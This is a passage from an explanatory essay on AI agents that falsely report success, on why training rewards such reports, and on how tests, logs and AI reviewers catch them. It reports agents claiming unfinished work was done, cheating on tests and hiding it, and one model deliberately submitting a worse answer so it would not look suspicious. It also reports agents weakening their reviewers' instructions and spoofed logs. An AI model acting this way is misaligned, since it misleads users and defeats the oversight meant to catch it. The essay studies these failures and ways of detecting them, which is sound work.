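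$d$ might rise as errors fall. In Guo's tests, agents concealed subtle failures more often than obvious ones. If better agents mostly eliminate the obvious failures, the remaining ones will be the kind agents rarely admit. How much this matters depends on where $d$ starts. From 80%, it can rise by only a quarter, to 100%, so a fall in errors of more than a fifth would outweigh any rise in $d$. From agent A's 10%, it could rise tenfold, so a developer who cut errors in half could still end up with a less trustworthy agent.

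### People check less as failures get rarer

The formula assumes that users keep checking in the same way as the agent changes. Research on automation gives good reason to doubt that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, so a change in how carefully people check would affect most of these systems.

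Users also judge an agent by the failures they see, so an agent that hides failures gets more trust than its accuracy justifies. Someone who never checks sees 180 failures from agent A and 10 from agent B, so B looks eighteen times as reliable, though its error rate is only a quarter of A's.

Psychologists call the resulting drop in vigilance "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less because they expect it to work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had many other things to attend to. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses the analogy of a lumberjack to describe how more automation improves routine performance but makes people respond much worse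 when something goes wrong.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes an older experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people used an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to catch, and did worse than people who had no aid. The effect has carried over to AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they already thought well of AI, or if correcting it took extra effort, as opening a log does.

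Rarity makes failures harder to catch even for people who are looking for them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, since the second was obviously an experiment, but laboratory results show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that when Wolfe and others made targets appear in 50%, 10% and 1% of images, participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets.

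Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people distinguish rare targets just as well as common ones but demand more evidence before they report one. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. A user who checks report after report and finds each one true is presumably in much the same position. (Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate.)

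Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote misses anything that most of them miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses. The exception was a condition in which 10% of the items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them.

All these search experiments involve people looking at things, so the findings apply to checks that depend on reading, such as comparing a summary with a set of contracts. Rerunning a test suite, by contrast, gives the same result however bored the developer is.

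Suppose the users of agents B and C check every report and miss hidden failures at the radiologists' rates, 12% for B and 30% for C. This exaggerates the effect, because the radiologists' targets went from 50% of cases to 1%, a far wider gap than the one between B's 4.0% and C's 0.8%. Even so, about 0.5% of B's reported successes would be failures that nobody caught, against 0.24% of C's, so C's advantage would shrink from fivefold to twofold. C would be worse if its user stopped checking altogether, because the full 0.8% would then get through.

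By the rule above, it is right to stop checking whenever a hidden failure costs less than 125 checks. Complacency is harmful when people stop because the agent seems reliable, without considering what a failure would cost, and so stop checking the payroll as well as the newsletter.

### Better agents get harder jobs

An agent's error rate applies only to a particular mix of tasks, and users change the mix. Anthropic's study of Claude Code in early 2026 offers some evidence of this. According to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, the time the agent worked without stopping in the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models could not be the only cause. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the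 other likely causes as growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product. Duration is only a proxy for difficulty, though, and the longest sessions come from the heaviest users.

The effect on $q$ can be large. Suppose agent C fails 1% of the tasks its user has always given it, and the user is so pleased that half of its work now consists of harder tasks, of which it fails 20%. Its overall error rate is 10.5%. If it still hides 80% of its failures, 8.6% of its reports of success are false, more than twice the figure for agent B on the old tasks. The user has less reason to believe C's reports, even though C is a better agent. The user may still be better off, because C now completes 80% of some jobs that nobody would have delegated before. The danger is that the user will trust reports about the harder tasks because C was reliable on the old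 ones. A user who keeps the two kinds of work separate can go on trusting reports about the old tasks while checking the new ones.

The same Anthropic study offers some evidence against the claim that users simply stop paying attention. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, reports that experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. This doesn't show whether experienced users check the agent's final report, because users interrupt when they see something going wrong while the agent works, and they can't see a hidden failure.

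### Rare errors in large numbers

Even a very low error rate produces many failures if enough people use the agent. Lior argues in PhillyVoice that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks happens about 100 times a day. Her examples include benefits applications with wrong information and payments the user never approved. Her figure covers all mistakes. If agents hid 80% of them, users would receive about 80 false reports of success a day.

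*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies the same reasoning to the roughly 2% of sessions with severe overselling, meaning overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences. It argues that even a low rate per session adds up to many incidents because agents write a growing share of production code. In one severe case, the tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent wrote a list of product decisions the user had supposedly made and saved it in the project, where other agents would treat it as settled. The user noticed only because they didn't remember being asked.

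A large number of incidents is not by itself a reason for any particular person to stop delegating. The user of agent C faces the same 0.8% rate whether ten people use it or ten million. Human workers across an economy also make thousands of mistakes a day, and the benefits of delegating also grow with the number of tasks.

Scale matters more when a single failure can do very large harm, because a one-in-a-million disaster becomes likely to happen somewhere once agents do millions of tasks. It also matters when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Users can decide whether a check is worth doing to avoid harm to themselves, but the homicide unit that might have had to investigate a false tip had no say in how carefully anybody tested the model. The total number of failures can also rise while agents improve. If developers cut the number of hidden failures per task tenfold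 while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, each user has a much more reliable agent, but everyone else is exposed to ten times as many hidden failures.

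## Why do agents misreport, and has training reduced it?

Hidden failures would become rarer if agents admitted more of their failures, and developers have tried to train them to do this. In May 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its coding models had gone from admitting defeat on 15% of impossible tasks to admitting it on 85%. But when Smyth and colleagues gave their file reviews to three OpenAI models released in 2026, the agents left 219 reviews incomplete and disclosed this in only 14. Both results could be right, and the way agents learn to misreport helps explain why.

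### How training can reward a false report

After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to fix the shop's double charge and the grader reads only the final message. One attempt fixes the bug and reports the fix. Another fails but reports a fix, and a third fails and reports the failure. The grader gives the first two the same high score and the third a low one, so the model learns to report a fix whether or not it has made one.

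A grader that also runs tests will catch some of the false reports. Say that a report of success scores 1, or 0 if the grader finds that it is false, and that an admission of failure scores $a$. If the grader catches a share $k$ of false reports, an agent that has failed can expect $1-k$ for claiming success and $a$ for admitting failure. Honesty pays better only when

$$a > 1 - k$$

If a false report of success scores 1 when the grader accepts it and 0 when the grader catches it, an agent's incentive to be honest depends on the score for admitting failure. If an admission scores 0, honesty never scores higher on average, and even a perfect grader only makes the two options equal. If an admission scores 0.3, honesty scores higher on average only when the grader catches more than 70% of false reports.

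Hard tasks add to the pressure to misreport. Smyth and colleagues point out that doing the work and reporting it may go together when a task is easy. As tasks become harder or more tedious, the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it takes as little as before.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this should teach a model to bluff, and tested that prediction on small open-weight models. In one set-up, the model must call a Python function correct or buggy. A verdict of "buggy" needs a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program checks it. A verdict of "correct" needs no evidence and always earns the same reward. One function was supposed to compute a term of an arithmetic progression but subtracted 2 where it should have subtracted 1. Given a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it returned 7 as the fifth term instead of 9,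 so those inputs are a valid counterexample.

Let $b$ be the reward for "correct", $r$ the reward for a valid counterexample and $p$ the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$ for certain. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

With $r=1$ and $b=0.5$, honesty is the better strategy if the model finds a valid counterexample seven times in ten, but not if the bugs are so subtle that it finds one four times in ten.

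Once a model starts to bluff, it is hard to bring back. The training algorithm generates $n$ answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the model answers "buggy" with probability $h$, the average push towards that answer on a buggy function is proportional to

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(pr-b)$$

Training has nothing to compare when all the answers in a group are the same, so its push weakens as the answers become unanimous. When 2% of the answers are honest, the push is about 13 times weaker than when half of them are.

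Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven set-ups, including logic problems and school maths questions that the model could decline to answer. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as the model being honest on at most 20% of the relevant items. When the ratio was below 1, models generally collapsed unless training improved their counterexamples or proofs fast enough to raise it above 1.

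The correct functions also had an effect, because rewarding the model for truthfully calling them correct makes it more likely to call buggy functions correct too. This effect is strong early in training and weakens once the model has learned to recognise the correct functions. In the one run that used only buggy functions, honesty rose from the start. An agent's easy tasks may have the same effect. Each time training rewards a truthful "done", the agent may become slightly more likely to say "done" on tasks where it is false.

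These models are tiny by current standards and give one verdict instead of working for hours. The researchers also chose to reward an unchecked verdict. Their experiments show how ordinary training could teach misreporting, but not how much of the misreporting in commercial agents arose this way.

### What an agent might have learned

OpenAI gives a similar explanation for o3, the model that claimed to have used a laptop it didn't have. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Smyth's team cites studies in which human graders judged confidently worded answers to be more factual, and in which training on human feedback made models more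 convincing but not more often correct.

Other pressures encourage agents to do less work. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune that human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers are expensive, and he says pushing too far makes models quietly do less than users asked. Nolan reports an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. Pressure to save effort could explain why it left 69 files unopened, but not why it claimed to have finished them, since "I checked 11 of the 80" would have been just as short.

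A second explanation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, applies even if the grader has no flaws. Suppose all the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Aiming to do the work would then have earned the same scores as aiming to report it done, and the model could have learned either goal. The difference would appear only later, when a user set a task so tedious that a model with the second goal would report it done without doing it.

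In his Redwood Research piece, Greenblatt attributes misreporting to "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general drive to look as if one has done well. He thinks this drive is made up of many habits that worked in training, not a deliberate plan. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check, so his account overlaps with specification gaming. It mainly adds a description of the tendencies the model has after training.

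One of Greenblatt's examples shows how such a drive might look in practice. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its tasks could run at the same time and could stop partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

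Some false claims may arise without any drive to impress. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single mathematical proof with a planted error. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without saying so. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

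The main explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What happened in training | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | False reports of success earned high scores | Training records that contain such reports; fewer misreports after the developer improves the grader on the same tasks |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The model did the work it reported, so false reports hardly ever arose | Training records with almost no false reports; misreporting that begins only on tasks harder than those in training |
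| Apparent-success-seeking | Poor grading of hard-to-check work left a general drive to look successful | Misreporting that spreads to new kinds of task and continues even when the agent expects graders to reward honesty |

Only the developers hold the training records, but there is some evidence on what happens when a model's expectations about its grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of o3 saved during its training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of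 honesty to a supervisor.

In a late version, the copy that expected the grader to reward completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that expected it to reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that training had made the model much more responsive to what it expected a grader to reward. This fits specification gaming better than a fixed habit of looking successful.

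The experiment is limited evidence about agents' reports. Unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, these versions had no safety training, and breaking a promise during a task isn't the same as misdescribing the work afterwards. The result is still a reason to be careful with honesty tests, because the late version usually kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded. An agent like it could pass any test it recognised as a test of honesty and still misreport elsewhere.

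The model probably still has the information it fails to report. In one of their logic set-ups, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from a model's internal activity after it had collapsed into bluffing. They did this with a simple statistical tool fitted before the training. This is encouraging because teaching a model to report what it already represents is presumably easier than teaching it something new.

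### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI's first remedy was to train models on tasks they could not do. Its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes early tests of codex-1, a version of o3 for software engineering. When given an extremely difficult or impossible task, such as changing code that didn't exist, codex-1 often claimed to have finished.

OpenAI then altered real programming environments and generated artificial ones to create obstacles. For example, a key file might be missing, or the task might assume a different project from the one in the folder. The grader penalised results that didn't match what the model had done and rewarded it for acknowledging missing resources, limitations and uncertainty. In the terms used above, OpenAI raised both $a$ and $k$. On a set of artificial test cases, the share in which codex-1 correctly said it couldn't complete the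 task rose from 15% to 85%.

If this change carried over to ordinary work, it would make agent B's reports about as reliable as agent C's in the earlier example. But OpenAI tested it on the same general kind of obstacle that it had used in training, and the figures are the company's own.

Rewarding admissions risks teaching an agent to say that it can't do a feasible task, and the addendum also gives no figure for how often codex-1 did this. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar problem in their code models. When they set $pr/b$ to 3, so that a proven bug earned a much larger reward than a verdict of "correct", one model recognised only 45% of the correct functions as correct, and the other 52%. At a ratio of 2, both models recognised about as many as before training. Developers therefore have to reward admissions enough to make honesty worthwhile, but not so much that the agent gives up too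 easily.

### A separate report that is scored only for honesty

OpenAI's later method, which produced the model described earlier that confessed to most of its hallucinations, avoids part of this trade-off by separating the two scores. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the model first answers and is then asked for a confession, which lists what the answer was supposed to do, says whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertain judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this doesn't affect the main answer's score. A model that cheated on a test can therefore score higher by admitting it.

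In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that its counts might not be exact, but it labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" anyway, which could have misled a careless grader. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of failures it didn't confess would be higher. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its failures. That would still be far below the rates in OverclaimBench, although the tests differ.

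OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. During training, the model's main answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure, even though the confession grader was just as easy to fool. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. If that holds for larger models and longer tasks, developers could train agents to report honestly on work that their graders can't judge well.

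OpenAI calls its confession method a proof of concept and says it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused, for example because it hadn't noticed its mistake, and honesty training would do little about those. The model's ordinary answer can also still be misleading, so a user who delegates a job would benefit only if the product requested a confession and displayed it. Developers would also have to avoid penalising the model for behaviour it confesses to, since that would presumably teach it to hide that behaviour again.

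### Why GPT-5.6 can still do badly

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models more than a year after it described the training on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues report how those models and Anthropic's handled the reviews they left incomplete.

| Models | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) | 219 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 6.4% |
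| Claude (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5) | 189 | 65.1% | 7.9% | 27.0% |

Codex-1's 85% and GPT-5.6's 6.4% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the training failed or wore off. OpenAI's 85% is how often codex-1 admitted that a task was impossible. The 6.4%, like the other percentages in the table, covers feasible tasks that the agent chose not to finish. A missing file produces an error message and gives the agent an excuse that doesn't reflect badly on it. When the agent simply doesn't open a file, there is no error to report, and disclosing the omission means admitting that it didn't follow the request. GPT-5.6 might do very well on OpenAI's test and still do badly on the tasks in the table.

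There is also no earlier version of GPT-5.6 to compare it with. Without honesty training, it might have misled in all 219 reviews, or made false claims in many more of them. OverclaimBench shows that whatever training these models received didn't solve the problem on long file reviews, but it can't show whether the training helped.

The GPT-5.6 models made fewer false claims than the Claude models but misled more often overall, 93.6% of the time against 73.0%, because they so often said nothing about the gap. One possible cause is a grader that penalises false statements but overlooks omissions. Another is the companies' different coding tools, which give the models different instructions.

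Smyth and colleagues doubt a narrow correction will work, because the pressure to appear finished exists throughout the later stages of training. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not when the models worked as agents. Smyth's team recommends measuring the accuracy of reports separately by comparing each report with the agent's full record, so developers can distinguish improvements in reporting from improvements in the work itself.

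### What developers' own tests can miss

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for false claims of success, but a good score on a company's test may not carry over to its customers' work. In a Redwood Research piece, Greenblatt writes that Anthropic's system cards led him to expect well-behaved models, but that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse in his own use. He attributes part of the difference to his unusually hard tasks and part to Anthropic overfitting to its own measures, which would improve the scores more than the behaviour. He also points out that misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do. That limit moves with each model, so a fixed set of test tasks will become too easy to provoke misbehaviour.

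He was cautious about Anthropic's claim that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the best aligned it had released. The model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Mythos's system card also describes an incident that fits the idea of gaming a grader unusually well. According to Højmark and colleagues, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

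OpenAI's recent results are mixed too. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the models are more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work, such as by taking actions nobody asked for, though the rates remain low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more serious problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited flaws in the test set-up, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

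Cheating on a test isn't the same as misreporting to a customer, but covering up the cheating comes close. OpenAI also concedes part of the objection to delegation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the system card as saying that, particularly on long coding tasks, "it is important for users to supervise the agent's work". Transformer replies that inexperienced users probably won't notice an agent overstepping until it has done the damage, and that such agents are sold on not needing supervision.

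### Greenblatt's forecasts

In a Redwood Research piece in April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from agents. He put the chance that it would be virtually eliminated at about 45%. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for the agents of 2027 as his own tasks were for the agents he was using, so improvement on the old tasks alone wouldn't be enough. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early without good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

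The early signs are not very encouraging, though they don't settle the forecasts. The GPT-5.6 models came out three months after he wrote, and OverclaimBench found that every model tested gave misleading reports on most of its incomplete reviews. But those were file reviews, not the long research projects he had in mind, and his one-year period runs to April 2027.

Greenblatt expects progress on the failures that customers notice, because companies have a commercial reason to fix them. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automated tests don't help and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work. In the simple model above, $k$ is low for such tasks, so a false report is likely to earn more than an admission of failure. The contracts job is a milder example. If checking an agent's list of risky clauses takes a lawyer nearly as long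 as reading the contracts, the people grading such lists in training will miss many of the same errors as the user. OpenAI's experiment with the weak grader is the best reason to hope that honesty can improve even on such tasks, but it used a small amount of training and measured confessions, not the reports that users normally read.

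## Can logs, tests and reviewers replace trust in the report?

Users don't have to trust an agent's report if somebody can check it. This is the main reply to the objection, and it holds even if developers never manage to train agents to report honestly. The shop's programmer can run the tests, compare the agent's message with the log, or ask a colleague or another AI system to review the change. If one of those checks catches false reports reliably and with little effort, it hardly matters that the agent sometimes makes them.

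### Tests and the state of the system

If an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way to their card, a program can look for the refund in the airline's database. If there isn't one, the claim is false. Advani's study of simulated customer service relied on checks like this one. Confident wording can't affect the result because the program never reads the message.

Agents may also make fewer false claims when the customer can check the result. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system, agents falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of their failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently, they did so in 3%. But the telecom set had only 15 false claims, and its tasks differed in other ways, so Advani offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

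A test covers only the conditions its author thought of. Suppose the shop charges twice only when a payment times out and the customer tries again. A test that buys one item in the ordinary way would pass both before and after the agent's fix, whether or not the fix worked. The programmer needs a test that retries a payment after a timeout, so that it fails on the old code and passes on the new code only if the fix worked. Running such a test takes seconds, but somebody has to understand the bug to write it.

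Yang and colleagues found the same gap in real coding sessions. One task required an agent to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, structures that speed up searches. Two index tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables with a certain kind of key, its code stopped before adding the indexes, and the tests hadn't exposed this.

It also matters who reads the result. In another session, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors and untidy formatting in code, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". It saw that the linter had checked 236 files and reported "All clean," although the remaining line showed only that the linter had run. A later check found a formatting error. If the user had run the linter, they would have seen the full output.

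Checks of the final state also don't show how the agent got there. Advani cites work by Cao and others, who found that on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, 27% to 78% of the runs that passed the final-state check had broken rules along the way, for example by skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication. A final-state check would also have passed OpenAI's research model, which completed its programming task but used somebody else's test funds.

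### Matching claims to the log

A log can partly replace trust in the report because it records the agent's steps as well as the outcome. A reviewer can split the report into separate claims and look for the record that would confirm or contradict each one. If the agent claims that it ran the tests and they passed, the log should contain the command and output showing that they passed. To check a claim that the agent never contacted a customer, the reviewer has to search every tool call, because a single message would refute it.

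A program can do the simplest checks of a report against the record of a run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires a pointer to evidence for every claim about a recorded run and rejects any claim without a usable pointer before checking anything else. The system then uses fixed rules to check things such as whether the agent called a tool, what it entered, and whether the action changed the final state. A separate checker handles claims that need interpretation.

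Longer jobs are harder because the evidence for one claim may be spread over dozens of steps. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool that arranges a coding agent's log around its claims. It works in three steps:

1. The tool copies the session's transcript unchanged, and a fixed program divides it into messages, tool calls and results.
2. A language model groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting files or validating a result.
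3. The model links the pieces with labelled relations. For example, a command *produces* a file, a test has *checked* the file, and the test result *supports* a claim.

A reviewer can then start from a claim in the report and follow the links back to the original records. In one trial, Kim's team asked an agent to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function had to find the shortest route through a list of stops in a given order. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run. The links showed that an earlier run had tested the route-finding, and that the agent had later added protection against missing stops and tested that separately. The reviewer could see which test supported which part of the work.

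Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions but don't measure whether it helps reviewers catch more misreports or finish sooner. They also warn that the language model's groupings and links may be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records accessible.

Yang's team measured how many false claims a log check can catch. Their program, FaithDetector, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the log up to that point and instructions based on the kinds of misreport the team had found. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the log. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims that people had already checked, taken from 409 reports.

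| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 of 484 | 195 of 484 |
| False alarms on faithful claims | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |

Macro-F1 combines the share of problems caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims. The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages Yang and colleagues report. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing some software had created a particular file, because the agent hadn't confirmed it. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

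FaithDetector missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims. Of the 1,893 claims it would leave unflagged, 63, or about one in 30, would be false, compared with about one in five of all claims before screening. By the rule in the section on error rates, checking an unflagged claim by hand would be worthwhile only if a false one did more than about 30 times as much harm as the effort of checking. For a five-minute check, a false claim would have to waste more than two and a half hours of work, so a developer could reasonably skip the check for most small changes.

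In the corrupted payroll case, where the harm was 10,000 times the cost of a check, the user would still have to check every claim. On the same mix of claims, FaithDetector would need to catch about 99.96% of the false ones before the user could stop checking every claim. Running the program a second time wouldn't necessarily help, because it may well miss the same claims. FaithDetector also judges only the claims it finds in a report, so if an agent doesn't mention that it switched off an alert, FaithDetector may have nothing to check.

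Checking a report against a log also assumes that the log is complete and true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, the software packages that run agents, and found that in every one, only the framework itself wrote the log. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, SWE-agent refuses the message, asks for one call and records neither the message nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, it left calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing. Agents can also interfere with the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found spoofed tool records in some transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

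A digital seal shows only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, so it can't reveal that the software wrote a false log. When Dai's team made one framework write false logs in 28 runs, the seal passed verification every time. They added a second record, kept outside the agent's software, of the messages to and from the model, the processes that start and the files that change. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. With only the log, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and a human panel noticed about a third.

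Most logs are probably reliable even without a second record to check them against. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with a second record and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. In everyday use, the bigger problem is the work of reading the logs. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a model checking whether computer-use agents had followed a policy scored 0.896 with the full log, which averaged about 16,800 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads). With a summary of about 2,100 tokens, the score fell to 0.770, mainly because the summary left out the file contents and command outputs that contained the evidence.

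Agents could reduce the work of checking by including evidence in their reports. For the plugin that an agent had tested only against a stand-in, Yang and colleagues suggest that the report name the test, say it used a stand-in and add that start-up in the real program "remains to be checked". A user could act on that without opening the log. The suggestion is untested, and an agent could still misdescribe the evidence it cites.

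### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system is an attractive reviewer because it can read a long log in seconds and doesn't get bored. In his Redwood Research piece, Greenblatt finds that a separate copy of the model gives a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he tells it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work.

On harder work, the agent's write-up sometimes convinces the reviewer that the agent has achieved something it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody told them what to look for. When agents started reviewers themselves, their instructions sometimes made the review much less critical. If a reviewer found unfinished work, agents also made excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist, and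 reviewers often accepted them.

Greenblatt noticed that the reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated and oversold its work achieved less but looked better. Weak graders make the same mistake in training. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how often the reviewers failed, and his projects were unusually demanding.

In a controlled test of this weakness, Advani had five language models read customer-service conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Each score was the chance that a model would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. It didn't help to tell the models exactly what the task required or to ask them to work through the conversation step by step.

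The way the agent ended the conversation influenced the judges. Three of the five rated conversations with confident language, such as "successfully" or "all set", 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. An agent that admitted failure therefore looked worse than one that failed and claimed success. Removing the closing message helped four of the judges, but the best still scored only 0.64. The judges also did badly on a benchmark that showed them only a list of the agent's actions, apparently because they took a long list as a sign of success.

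A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to accompany false successes. When it could flag 10% of the conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge caught 13%. Half of its alarms were false, which is tolerable if a person checks the database. But it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of the program and the judges in about 20% to 25% of cases. The program is useful for deciding which reports to check first, but training agents to avoid being flagged by it might only teach them different wording.

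Advani's low scores and FaithDetector's high ones are compatible. Advani's judges were older models that gave a verdict on a whole task, while FaithDetector compares individual claims with the log. FaithDetector's instructions alone account for much of its performance, since GPT-6 Astra with a plain prompt caught 27 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful claims. An AI reviewer is therefore likely to do better when given specific claims to check than when asked whether the job is done.

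The reviewer's findings may also contain false claims. Dai and colleagues asked three models to identify the fault that an agent had tried to fix and to quote their evidence from the log. The models named the right fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But between 4% and 15% of their quotations did not appear anywhere in the material, and each model greatly overestimated how much of its evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. A user can easily catch invented quotations by requiring the reviewer to quote the log and having a program search for each quotation.

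### Human reviewers

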